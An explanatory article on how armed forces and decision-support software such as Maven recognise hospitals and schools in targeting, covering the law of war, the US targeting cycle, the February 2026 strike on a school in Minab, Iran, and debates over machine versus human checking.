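# Human-machine teaming in recognising hospitals, schools and other protected sites in military targeting

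## How targets are chosen and how hospitals and schools are protected

Armed forces keep databases of places they may one day attack. In wartime they decide what to strike using those databases, satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports. Software now does part of this work. In human-machine teaming, software and people divide the finding, classifying and checking of targets, and a person approves the result. The team has to recognise protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, which the law of war shields from attack unless they lose that protection. Recording or treating a protected site as a military target is called misclassification. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* traces the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to this error.

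### The rules on distinction, verification and doubt

Most of the relevant law is in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, warring parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives.

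Article 52 defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The test therefore depends on the circumstances on the day of the attack, and a former barracks that is now a school does not meet it.

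Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must choose weapons and methods that keep incidental harm to civilians as low as they can, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the strike. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given the humanitarian and military circumstances. Britain recorded this reading when it ratified the treaty, and the US military shares it, as Boothby's commentary in the Articles of War series *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) notes.

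Under article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian building is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The treaty's examples include schools, houses and places of worship. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read this rule as a test of reasonableness in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In the passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, the judges held that nobody may attack such a building when it is not reasonable to believe that it serves military action.

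Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption applies only where there is doubt. If a file wrongly lists a school as a naval barracks and an analyst sees nothing to contradict it, the analyst has no doubt and the presumption does not apply. The duty to verify still does, and it is the only one of these rules that offers any protection when everybody believes a wrong record.

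Hospitals have additional protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) traces it to the Geneva Convention of 1864 and finds that state practice has by now established a duty to respect and protect all medical units, civilian or military. A hospital that belongs to the enemy's army is therefore protected too, until someone uses it for acts harmful to the other side. Whoever classifies the building cannot treat it as a lawful target just because the military owns it.

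### What binds the United States

As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. James A. Schoettler Jr explains that a state outside the treaty may have to look to customary international law. These are rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they must.

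Much of the Protocol applies to the United States as customary law. Just Security treats the definition of a military objective and the precautions of article 57 as custom. The protection of hospitals also binds the country by treaty, through the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The presumption of civilian use in case of doubt is contested. Nasu and Watts call its customary status unsettled and observe that even the ICRC's study of customary law leaves it out of the formal rules. But Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, notes that the United States has already accepted the same presumption, including for schools, in a treaty on mines and booby traps that it ratified in 1999.

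In July 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to say that commanders must presume a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The manual, first issued in 2015, had previously stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, described the new presumption as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and added that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments.

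Commentators disagree about how much this changed. Nasu and Watts think the new wording goes further than the treaty because it makes civilian status the starting point for everything a soldier sees, not only for doubtful cases. Voss thinks the practical effect is small because a commander still needs the same evidence to call a building military, though the different starting point may affect how people weigh that evidence. Neither version of the manual specifies how sure a commander must be. The current text requires an honest belief and reasonable professional judgement, and lists the factors that bear on that judgement: the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the military advantage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also reject a single threshold of certainty. A military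 lawyer in the first "Practical Concerns" article of Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* complains that some doubt is almost always present, and that a legal adviser must now invoke a presumption without being able to say what would overcome it.

The 2023 revision also added a less noticed section on verification, which probably matters more than the presumption for a building with an inaccurate database record. An old database entry is itself "available information", so it can displace the presumption before anyone has looked at the building. The section's examples of feasible precautions, as quoted by Voss, include fresh visual identification of the target and "reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals".

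### One target from nomination to approval

Just Security lists six phases in the US joint targeting cycle: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritisation, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Analysts determine whether a building is a school or a hospital during target development. An analyst might, for example, believe that a walled compound near a port is an ammunition depot.

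Someone nominates the compound, proposing it as a target because its loss would serve the commander's aims. It needs a target record, a database entry that gives what the place is, where it is and why it counts as military. Many compounds already have one. The main US database for these records is the Modernized Integrated Database, which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts work on. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former analyst's account that an internal rule requires them to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. Under US doctrine, targeting officers who use an existing entry are supposed to confirm that its data are current and review intelligence from all sources.

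Staff then compare the compound with the no-strike list, a database of places that forces may not attack without special review. The comparison works only if somebody has entered the protected site with its correct location and current use. A clinic that opened inside the compound last year may not be on the list, in which case the search will show no protected site there.

Staff then estimate what a strike would do to civilians and civilian buildings. The US method for this is called the collateral damage estimation methodology. The estimate depends on what staff believe the target is. If they believe the compound is an unoccupied depot, they may reasonably expect few civilian deaths, and their estimate will leave out the patients in the clinic.

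A military lawyer, or judge advocate, reviews the target at each level of command. The lawyer asks whether the facts in the file make the compound a lawful target. As Just Security observes of Minab, a legal review that rested on the stale classification would not have exposed it. (The legal offices are themselves in flux: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an overhaul of them in March 2026, as Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) reported.)

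Target vetting checks before the strike that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current. In US doctrine, it is a standard part of developing a planned target. Vetting tests the facts that the lawyer takes as given, but it helps only if the people doing it consult fresh images and reports, because if they just reread the old entry, they will confirm it. The commander then approves or refuses, and after approval the duty to cancel applies for as long as the strike can be stopped.

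The no-strike check, the harm estimate, the legal review, the vetting and the commander's decision are not independent, because all of them can start from the same target record. Where they do, an error in that record may pass the fifth check as easily as it passed the first. If the five checks were independent and each caught half of all misclassifications, only one in thirty-two would get through.

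The compound is a fixed target that planners can study in advance. US forces call planning such a strike deliberate targeting. In dynamic targeting, they strike something that has turned up at short notice, such as a rocket launcher on the move, and have only hours or minutes to answer the same questions. The word "feasible" in the law allows for this difference, since troops under fire may have no time for another drone pass. Voss suggests comparing the time needed to gather more information with the time left before the advantage disappears or the danger to friendly forces becomes immediate. There is usually time to recheck a building that has been in a database for years, so most of the excuses that the law allows for haste do not apply when the problem is an old record.

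### Where software enters

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and makes recommendations, which a person accepts or rejects. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes such systems as processing informants' reports, drone footage and intercepted communications to identify and even nominate targets. Like autonomous weapons, they match sensor data against a stored target profile, but a person then decides whether to use force.

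Software can be used at several steps. Image recognition marks objects such as vehicles or radar dishes in satellite pictures and video, which may prompt a nomination. Data fusion combines images, signals and written reports into one judgement about a place, which may go into the target record. Ranking puts the candidates in order, which determines the ones an officer sees first. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can condense a thick file into a paragraph for the reviewer, who may then not open the original reports and may miss a detail the summary left out, such as a playground.

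Palantir's Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software and combines many of these functions. According to a 2024 US release summarised in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it helps soldiers identify and strike targets and helps move approvals up the chain of command. NATO acquired a version in 2025. Woodcock and Dorsey report that Maven now also contains language models, including xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. Much about how Maven works is not public, and in March 2026 Chatham House found it unclear how far US forces were relying on it in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign there, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

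Long before any strike, people choose the target profiles and label the pictures from which the software learns. During the targeting process they nominate, interpret, vet, advise and approve. They also supply contextual judgement, which means using knowledge beyond the sensor data to decide what a place is and whether it may be attacked. Bo argues that distinction requires this judgement because the law requires more than recognising objects. Because people and software share the work, it can be hard to identify the source of a mistake. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that anyone can cleanly separate "human error" from the systems that shape how people receive their intelligence.

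### Two ways to be wrong

A targeting team can mistake a protected site for a military target and attack it, which engineers call a false positive, or mistake a military target for a protected site and spare it, which they call a false negative.

Suppose software scores 1,000 buildings by how military each one looks, and that 900 of them are military and 100 are protected. Staff treat every building above a chosen cut-off as a target. A low cut-off might select 855 military buildings and 10 protected ones. Raising it might reduce those numbers to 720 and 2, sparing eight schools or hospitals but also 135 military sites. Any method that simply demands more certainty involves this kind of trade-off. Better information can avoid it. For example, a recent photograph of children in the yard can remove a school from the list without removing any depots, though getting the photograph takes time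 and requires aircraft or satellites.

The same invented figures show why a single accuracy rate is a poor guide. The low cut-off classifies 94.5 per cent of the buildings correctly and the high one only 81.8 per cent, but the high one endangers far fewer protected sites. Software that labelled every building military would be 90 per cent accurate and would misclassify every school and hospital. Bo therefore wants developers to train and test for both kinds of error, and warns that a rate measured on one sample may not hold in the next war.

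The balance is partly a legal question, and the presumption in article 52(3) favours sparing the building. Critics warn that a spared launcher may fire again. The Pentagon argued in its old manual that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians, and *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) contends that the 2023 change to the manual could endanger both groups. Nasu and Watts ask whether soldiers will hesitate when they should shoot. Hesitation is a serious worry in a street fight, but much less so for a building that planners have had on file for years. The worry about defenders who hide behind civilians is harder to dismiss, because an army can easily move into a school.

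## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab occupied a two-storey building that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the paramilitary force that Iran maintains alongside its regular army. US target data still marked the building as military when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US missiles destroyed it that morning while pupils and staff were inside. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what the public knows about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, often in accounts that other outlets then repeated.

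### From base to school

Satellite images show the change of use fairly clearly. In 2013 the block stood inside the base. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found that a wall separated the two by 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. In images The New York Times (2026) examined, the watchtowers near the building disappear, three public entrances open, a sports field and other play areas appear on the asphalt, and the walls turn blue and pink. The play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017, and the school had a website and social media accounts. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), citing CNN, describes an image from December 2025 that shows people playing in the yard.

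Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school and that they did not know when it became one. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* dates the conversion to more than a decade before the attack.

The school kept its ties to the Guard. More than 30 schools in Iran share its name, and a teachers' union representative told the Associated Press that they serve families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base next door, and others came from the local Baluch population. These ties do not change the building's legal status, since the pupils were civilians and a school does not lose its protection by being next to a base. Military use could have changed that status. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged on 10 March that Iran was firing missiles from schools, but when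 The Washington Post asked for more, his office only referred to those remarks. The Guardian found no sign that this building had a military purpose.

The strikes also hit a health clinic on the same site. Like the school, the clinic was once part of the base, and according to NPR a wall cut it off between 2022 and 2024. US information about the compound was therefore out of date for at least two protected sites, the school and the clinic.

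### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. When the news reached Minab, the school's staff decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many parents were still on their way, or waiting at the door, when the missiles hit.

Accounts differ on when the strike happened. The provincial governor said 10.45. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was standing outside when the school was hit. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, that reconstructs attacks from images and testimony, puts the first strikes at about 11.22, which fits Karyanipak's account. In its reconstruction, published in July 2026 alongside a Sky News investigation,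 nine strikes landed within 90 seconds and the school was the fourth building hit.

The sources also disagree on how many missiles hit the school itself. Just Security wrote in March that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession, and Iran's education ministry said three had hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission later counted two. Two medics and a parent told Middle East Eye that some pupils survived the first blast and died in another after the principal had moved them to a prayer room.

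A video verified by The New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Israel has denied any part in the strike. The pattern of damage also suggests that the missiles hit where they were aimed. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery at Middlebury College, told NPR that the images showed "very precise targeting" and hits on almost every building in the compound. This points to a misclassification rather than a missile straying from the base, which would be a guidance failure that no check on the target record could have prevented.

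Reported death tolls have ranged from about 150 to more than 180. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the day after the attack and 168 soon afterwards. The New York Times cited Iranian officials for at least 175, while Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, cited state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, did the most careful count. It spent months matching names to open sources and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The claim that 168 children died probably misreports the earlier total of 168 deaths. The figure has since become a political symbol, which Iran's football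 team wore on pins at the World Cup.

### The inquiries

On 7 March, President Donald Trump blamed Iran for the strike (The Intercept, 2026). Four days later, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had coded the school building as a military target. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command, whether the agency had newer data, or why nobody had double-checked.

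Accounts differ on what the old entry contained. One of The Washington Post's anonymous sources said that the building was on file as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not tell whether planners had confused it with the building. Later reports describe a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility. These may be loose descriptions of one record, or the compound may have had several records. Preventing a similar strike depends on knowing whether the building's function was recorded wrongly or an accurate record was matched to the wrong building, because the two errors need different corrections.

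The Pentagon then opened a formal inquiry. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that it would take months and would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Two months later Cooper's headquarters was still reviewing the findings.

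The military normally assesses battle damage in three stages after a strike. Staff finished the first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence again. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, and that anonymous sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They added that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings from the interviews, although commanders still striking Iran might have learned from them. Another anonymous official replied that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage, and that it was slow because the failures went back years and through several layers.

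Members of Congress have pressed for the findings. In a letter of 13 July, senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date, and Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that they were still unpublished on 23 October. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, although Central Command had by then tightened its targeting procedures. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

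### The chances to catch the error

Six opportunities to notice the school appear in the reporting, beginning in 2019 and ending on the afternoon of the attack.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded the change at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, seven years before the strike. For historical reasons, the tool had no link to the official database from which staff develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. An anonymous US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the discovery had not been shared widely enough between agencies and the people developing targets did not know of it. This is the best supported of the six episodes because several outlets report it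 with matching details, though they may share sources.

CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on targets in Iran was years out of date. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Xinhua's summary says they appeared in both the Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, the system meant to replace it. Commanders received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams, and two of CNN's three anonymous sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency".

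CNN's sources also said that analysts, under pressure from the Pentagon to supply targets quickly, first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets, because these posed the most direct threat to US forces. They left lower-priority fixed sites until last, and some of those entries still relied on information a decade old when the war began. This order makes sense for protecting US forces, but it left the oldest records unchecked, and a building's use can change in ten years.

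Comparing images from different dates would have revealed the new wall at once. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual practice, based on interviews with former military officials. People review each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare images from different dates pixel by pixel. None of the officials knew whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. A reviewer who sees only one image, with a note that the compound is military, has little reason to request the comparison that would show the wall is new.

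The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used for the target were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and would have shown the wall, the entrances and the play areas, which had all appeared by then. Old imagery may therefore not explain the failure to recognise the school. People would instead have misread the images or not looked at them.

An internet search would also have found the school. Albergotti, citing Reuters, reports that a scan of Iranian business listings found it. Intelligence analysts either missed this information or failed to add it to the database, and the available accounts do not show which.

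Target vetting should have caught what the earlier steps missed. The Los Angeles Times describes it as optional under US doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but the newspaper could not establish whether it had started vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip the step on the first day of a new campaign. However, three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that older targets might not have gone through it again, given the speed and scale of the operation. In a letter of 24 July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to the school's presence on "lists of verified targets". If that phrase is accurate, somebody had marked the entry as checked, which would be worse than having no recorded check because it would have reassured everyone who handled the target afterwards.

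Legal review and the no-strike list also depended on identifying the building correctly. Military lawyers review Central Command's target list, and experts told Albergotti that the school would have been removed from it if anyone had recognised the building as a school. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon until 2025, said the no-strike list was well known to be out of date. Bloomberg's sources said specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

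The last opportunity to recognise the school came after it had been hit. Iranian news outlets began to report the attack on a girls' school at 1.47 p.m., and more missiles struck the site at about 2.30. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have reassessed their identification in between. This is a serious legal point because of the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. How much of an opportunity they had depends on the timing and on how fast a headquarters that was attacking targets across Iran could connect a foreign news item with an entry on its list. According to the New York Times, the base came under fire again within around two hours of the first strikes, in which case the second round could have begun before the first news reports appeared. A US official told the Associated Press that the military knew when the news broke that it had struck in the area, but took time to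 verify that a school was involved.

The strike has a close precedent in the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. That mistake happened without AI, which is one reason many officials looked first to the database for an explanation of the Minab strike.

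### The dispute over AI's part

The dispute is over whether the Maven Smart System passed on an old error and made people less likely to question it. No source with knowledge of the strike claims that software ordered it.

The first accounts mostly did not blame the technology. The officials who described the preliminary inquiry to The New York Times in March said that investigators had considered AI models and other data-processing programs, but that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and was an ordinary human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti's sources said that a fixed compound of this kind would have been on a target list compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or a web search could have prevented it.

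This last argument shows only that software could have found the school if someone had set it to look. That is a reason to use change detection before a strike, but it is not evidence of what Maven was doing in February. The account of old target lists is more persuasive, but much of it describes how US targeting normally works and does not come from people who had seen the file on this building.

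Other reporting from the same month gave Maven a larger role. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets during planning for the campaign, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly that Maven also helped choose which unit should strike and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. None of this shows that Maven was involved in the strike on the school. A former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming that it was, and expected the site to have been on a target list already. However, planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not determine whether the school was one of them.

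In September 2026, a Bloomberg investigation cited people involved in the Pentagon's own review, who described a "cascade of preventable failures" that included overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' account of the findings, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes.

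Much of this is compatible with the accounts from March. The false label was in the records before Maven recommended the site, so the original error came from people and their databases. The later reporting explains how the error survived. A recommendation from Maven contained no new evidence about the building, because it drew on the same bad record, but a busy officer could easily mistake it for a second opinion. This is the kind of influence that Völkerrechtsblog referred to.

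The Bloomberg account deserves more weight than the early denials on this point. Its sources took part in the review and spoke six months into it, while the officials quoted in March stressed that their findings were preliminary. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and people under investigation may find it convenient to blame a machine, but an institution that has invested heavily in Maven has an incentive not to blame it.

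If CNN's and Bloomberg's findings are both right, people in the same chain of command dismissed a database warning that the intelligence was stale and trusted a recommendation built on that intelligence. Researchers call the second mistake automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. The dismissed warning suggests that staff did not defer to software in general, and were more willing to accept output that let the work continue than output that would have stopped it.

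David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg had not reported otherwise. But a person can approve every strike without adding any safeguard, so the unpublished inquiry would have to establish whether the school was on an approved list before Maven ranked it, what the approving officer saw on the screen, and how long the officer looked.

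### Mistake, recklessness and the duty to verify

On 18 September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door. It also held that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

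"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime. The finding also attributes awareness to a state, but a prosecutor would have to show what a particular officer knew. The bypassed alerts could be decisive here. An officer who approved the strike after seeing a warning that the record was years old knew of the risk, whereas one who saw only a record marked "military" made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. The alerts also bear on the presumption of civilian status, since a notice that the information has expired is a good reason for doubt.

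A state can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime, and the case for a breach of the duty to verify is stronger than the case for a crime. In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, called the decision to proceed on such old intelligence "inexcusable". In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) revisited whether the available evidence establishes a violation of international humanitarian law.

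Planners could have left the school off the first day's target list until somebody had looked at a recent photograph, since nothing in the public record suggests that the building threatened anyone that morning. The best available defence is that the opening of a war leaves no time to recheck thousands of records. Officials told Bloomberg that Trump had asked in the last days of February for an overwhelming aerial assault, which left planners less time to compile targets, though Washington had helped to choose the day the war began.

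## Three views of where the checking should lie

Nobody defends the checks that passed the Minab school as a target, but people who study such strikes disagree about what should change. Some want software to compare far more images and records than analysts can. Others want people to make the judgement and to have enough time for it. A third group thinks that accurate target records, and someone whose job is to question them, matter more than whether people or software do the checking. Many writers agree with parts of more than one view.

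### More checking by machines

The fullest case for machine checking is older than the Iran war. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, written for CNA, a US research organisation that works for the Navy, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) draw on about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. They object that the debate over military AI has concentrated on whether it will attack the wrong people. They argue that armies also have a duty to take all feasible precautions, so they should be asking how AI could protect civilians.

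Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski found that in about half the cases troops had mistaken the civilians themselves for the target, whereas commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target. Precision weapons do not protect against this error, because they reliably hit whatever the crew has misidentified.

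The mistake can be a misperception, in which someone takes civilians for a threat, or a misassociation, in which someone attaches sound intelligence about an enemy to the wrong person or place. The public accounts of the Minab record are consistent with either.

The CNA paper proposes nine uses of AI. The last four in this table are its suggested starting points.

| Proposed use | What the software would do |
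|---|---|
| Civilian pattern of life | Build a picture of how civilians use an area from sensors, public mapping and local-language text |
| Wider harm estimate | Include effects on connected systems, such as power and water |
| Target development | Give analysts the same wider picture while they build the case for a target |
| Choice of weapon | Help planners fit the weapon to the risk to civilians |
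| Tactical patience | Prompt or impose a pause when risk factors are present |
| Protected symbols | Recognise a red cross or red crescent and alert the operator |
| Transient civilians | Watch the surroundings of a target and send an alert when someone enters |
| Change since the harm estimate | Compare the image behind the estimate with a newer one and point out differences, such as extra vehicles |
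| Misassociation alert | Warn that the vehicle now under surveillance is not the one that the crew first identified |

The starting points address weaknesses in how people watch a target. Drone operators often zoom in during the last moments before a strike, so they may not see a person walking into the area until it is too late to divert the weapon. A crew using an infrared camera may not see a coloured emblem on a hospital roof. Software can keep watching the wider scene while the crew concentrates on the target. Australia's armed forces have run field experiments on recognising protected symbols, with useful results. Lewis and Ilachinski add that an emblem does not prove that a site is protected, since the site may have lost its protection or an enemy may be misusing the emblem.

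Their most important observation is that military analysts count a visit to a suspected enemy address as a sign of threat but have no matching process for signs of civilian life. Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, the aid worker whom US forces mistook for a suicide bomber had reportedly stopped at the office of the humanitarian organisation where he worked. Software that held the addresses of aid offices could have presented that stop as a reason for doubt. It could also have flagged the family in the courtyard and triggered a pause.

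In a related proposal, Trusilo and Danks (2023) want aid groups to submit the locations of hospitals and aid operations directly to military intelligence systems. The software would confirm who sent the data, compare the location with satellite images, public photographs and intercepted calls, and tell the sender that the entry had gone through. Under the current system, humanitarian organisations email their locations to a central body, which passes them to the warring parties. In Syria, the UN humanitarian office forwarded this information without verifying it, and errors in the entries gave armies an excuse to distrust the whole system.

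They concede that aid groups have reason to fear handing over such data, since some forces attack humanitarian sites on purpose, and that an enemy could feed false locations into the system. They reply that armies have a duty to protect relief workers and cannot meet it without checked locations. This answer is reasonable for a field hospital whose operators want every side to know where it is. It would have done little for a school with ties to the Revolutionary Guard, whose staff had no such way to send its location to US Central Command.

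Albergotti reports the argument that AI would probably not have made the error at Minab, because it can take in far more information than the people who now do the work. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, whose rare crashes draw attention even though the cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. One weakness in the comparison is that regulators can count car crashes, while the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes involved AI. Albergotti also admits that automation raises the possible number of strikes and could "make deadly errors at scale".

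The four starting points in the CNA paper might all have missed the school. No account mentions a protective emblem on it, and the misassociation alert is for tracking vehicles. An alert about people entering the area would have required live video of the compound. Comparing two images shows only what has changed between them. If planners were working from 2019 pictures, as The Decoder reported, the signs of a school would have appeared in both the old and new pictures. The software would have needed a picture from about 2013 for comparison. The broader proposals, on civilian patterns of life and target development, fit the case better because they would bring in maps, websites and photographs, but the paper describes them most vaguely.

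The US military has nevertheless moved in this direction. Since the strike, Palantir has worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven on dozens of revisions, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection.

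Evidence that military AI has reduced harm in practice is harder to find. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for it in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found none. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

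These figures do not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the conditions for a strike. The earlier rate also rests on only about nine harmful strikes, so chance could explain the difference. US forces were using Maven to find people and vehicles in drone video, not to look for reasons to spare them. The Somali record is therefore evidence against the claim that AI makes targeting safer by itself, which Lewis and Ilachinski do not make, but it does little to test the CNA proposals. Lewis and Ilachinski observed in 2022 that no military was seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and called the remaining obstacle "a matter of will".

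### Human judgement, with time to use it

Those who want people to remain central base their case on the legal test for a military objective, which depends on a building's use and circumstances as well as its type. A sensor can record a wall, a vehicle or a telephone signal, but a person still has to decide what these mean.

An attack in Syria in 2019 illustrates the gap. Shabibi recounts that during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that the three men inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his account. If it is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

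This view applies even if the software is accurate. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid less attention to systems that advise people. Because a person still approves the strike, such systems have largely escaped regulation. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objects that the software shapes the choice before the person is involved. An officer who receives a ranked list of forty buildings, each with a short summary, can accept or refuse every one, but has not chosen which buildings deserved attention.

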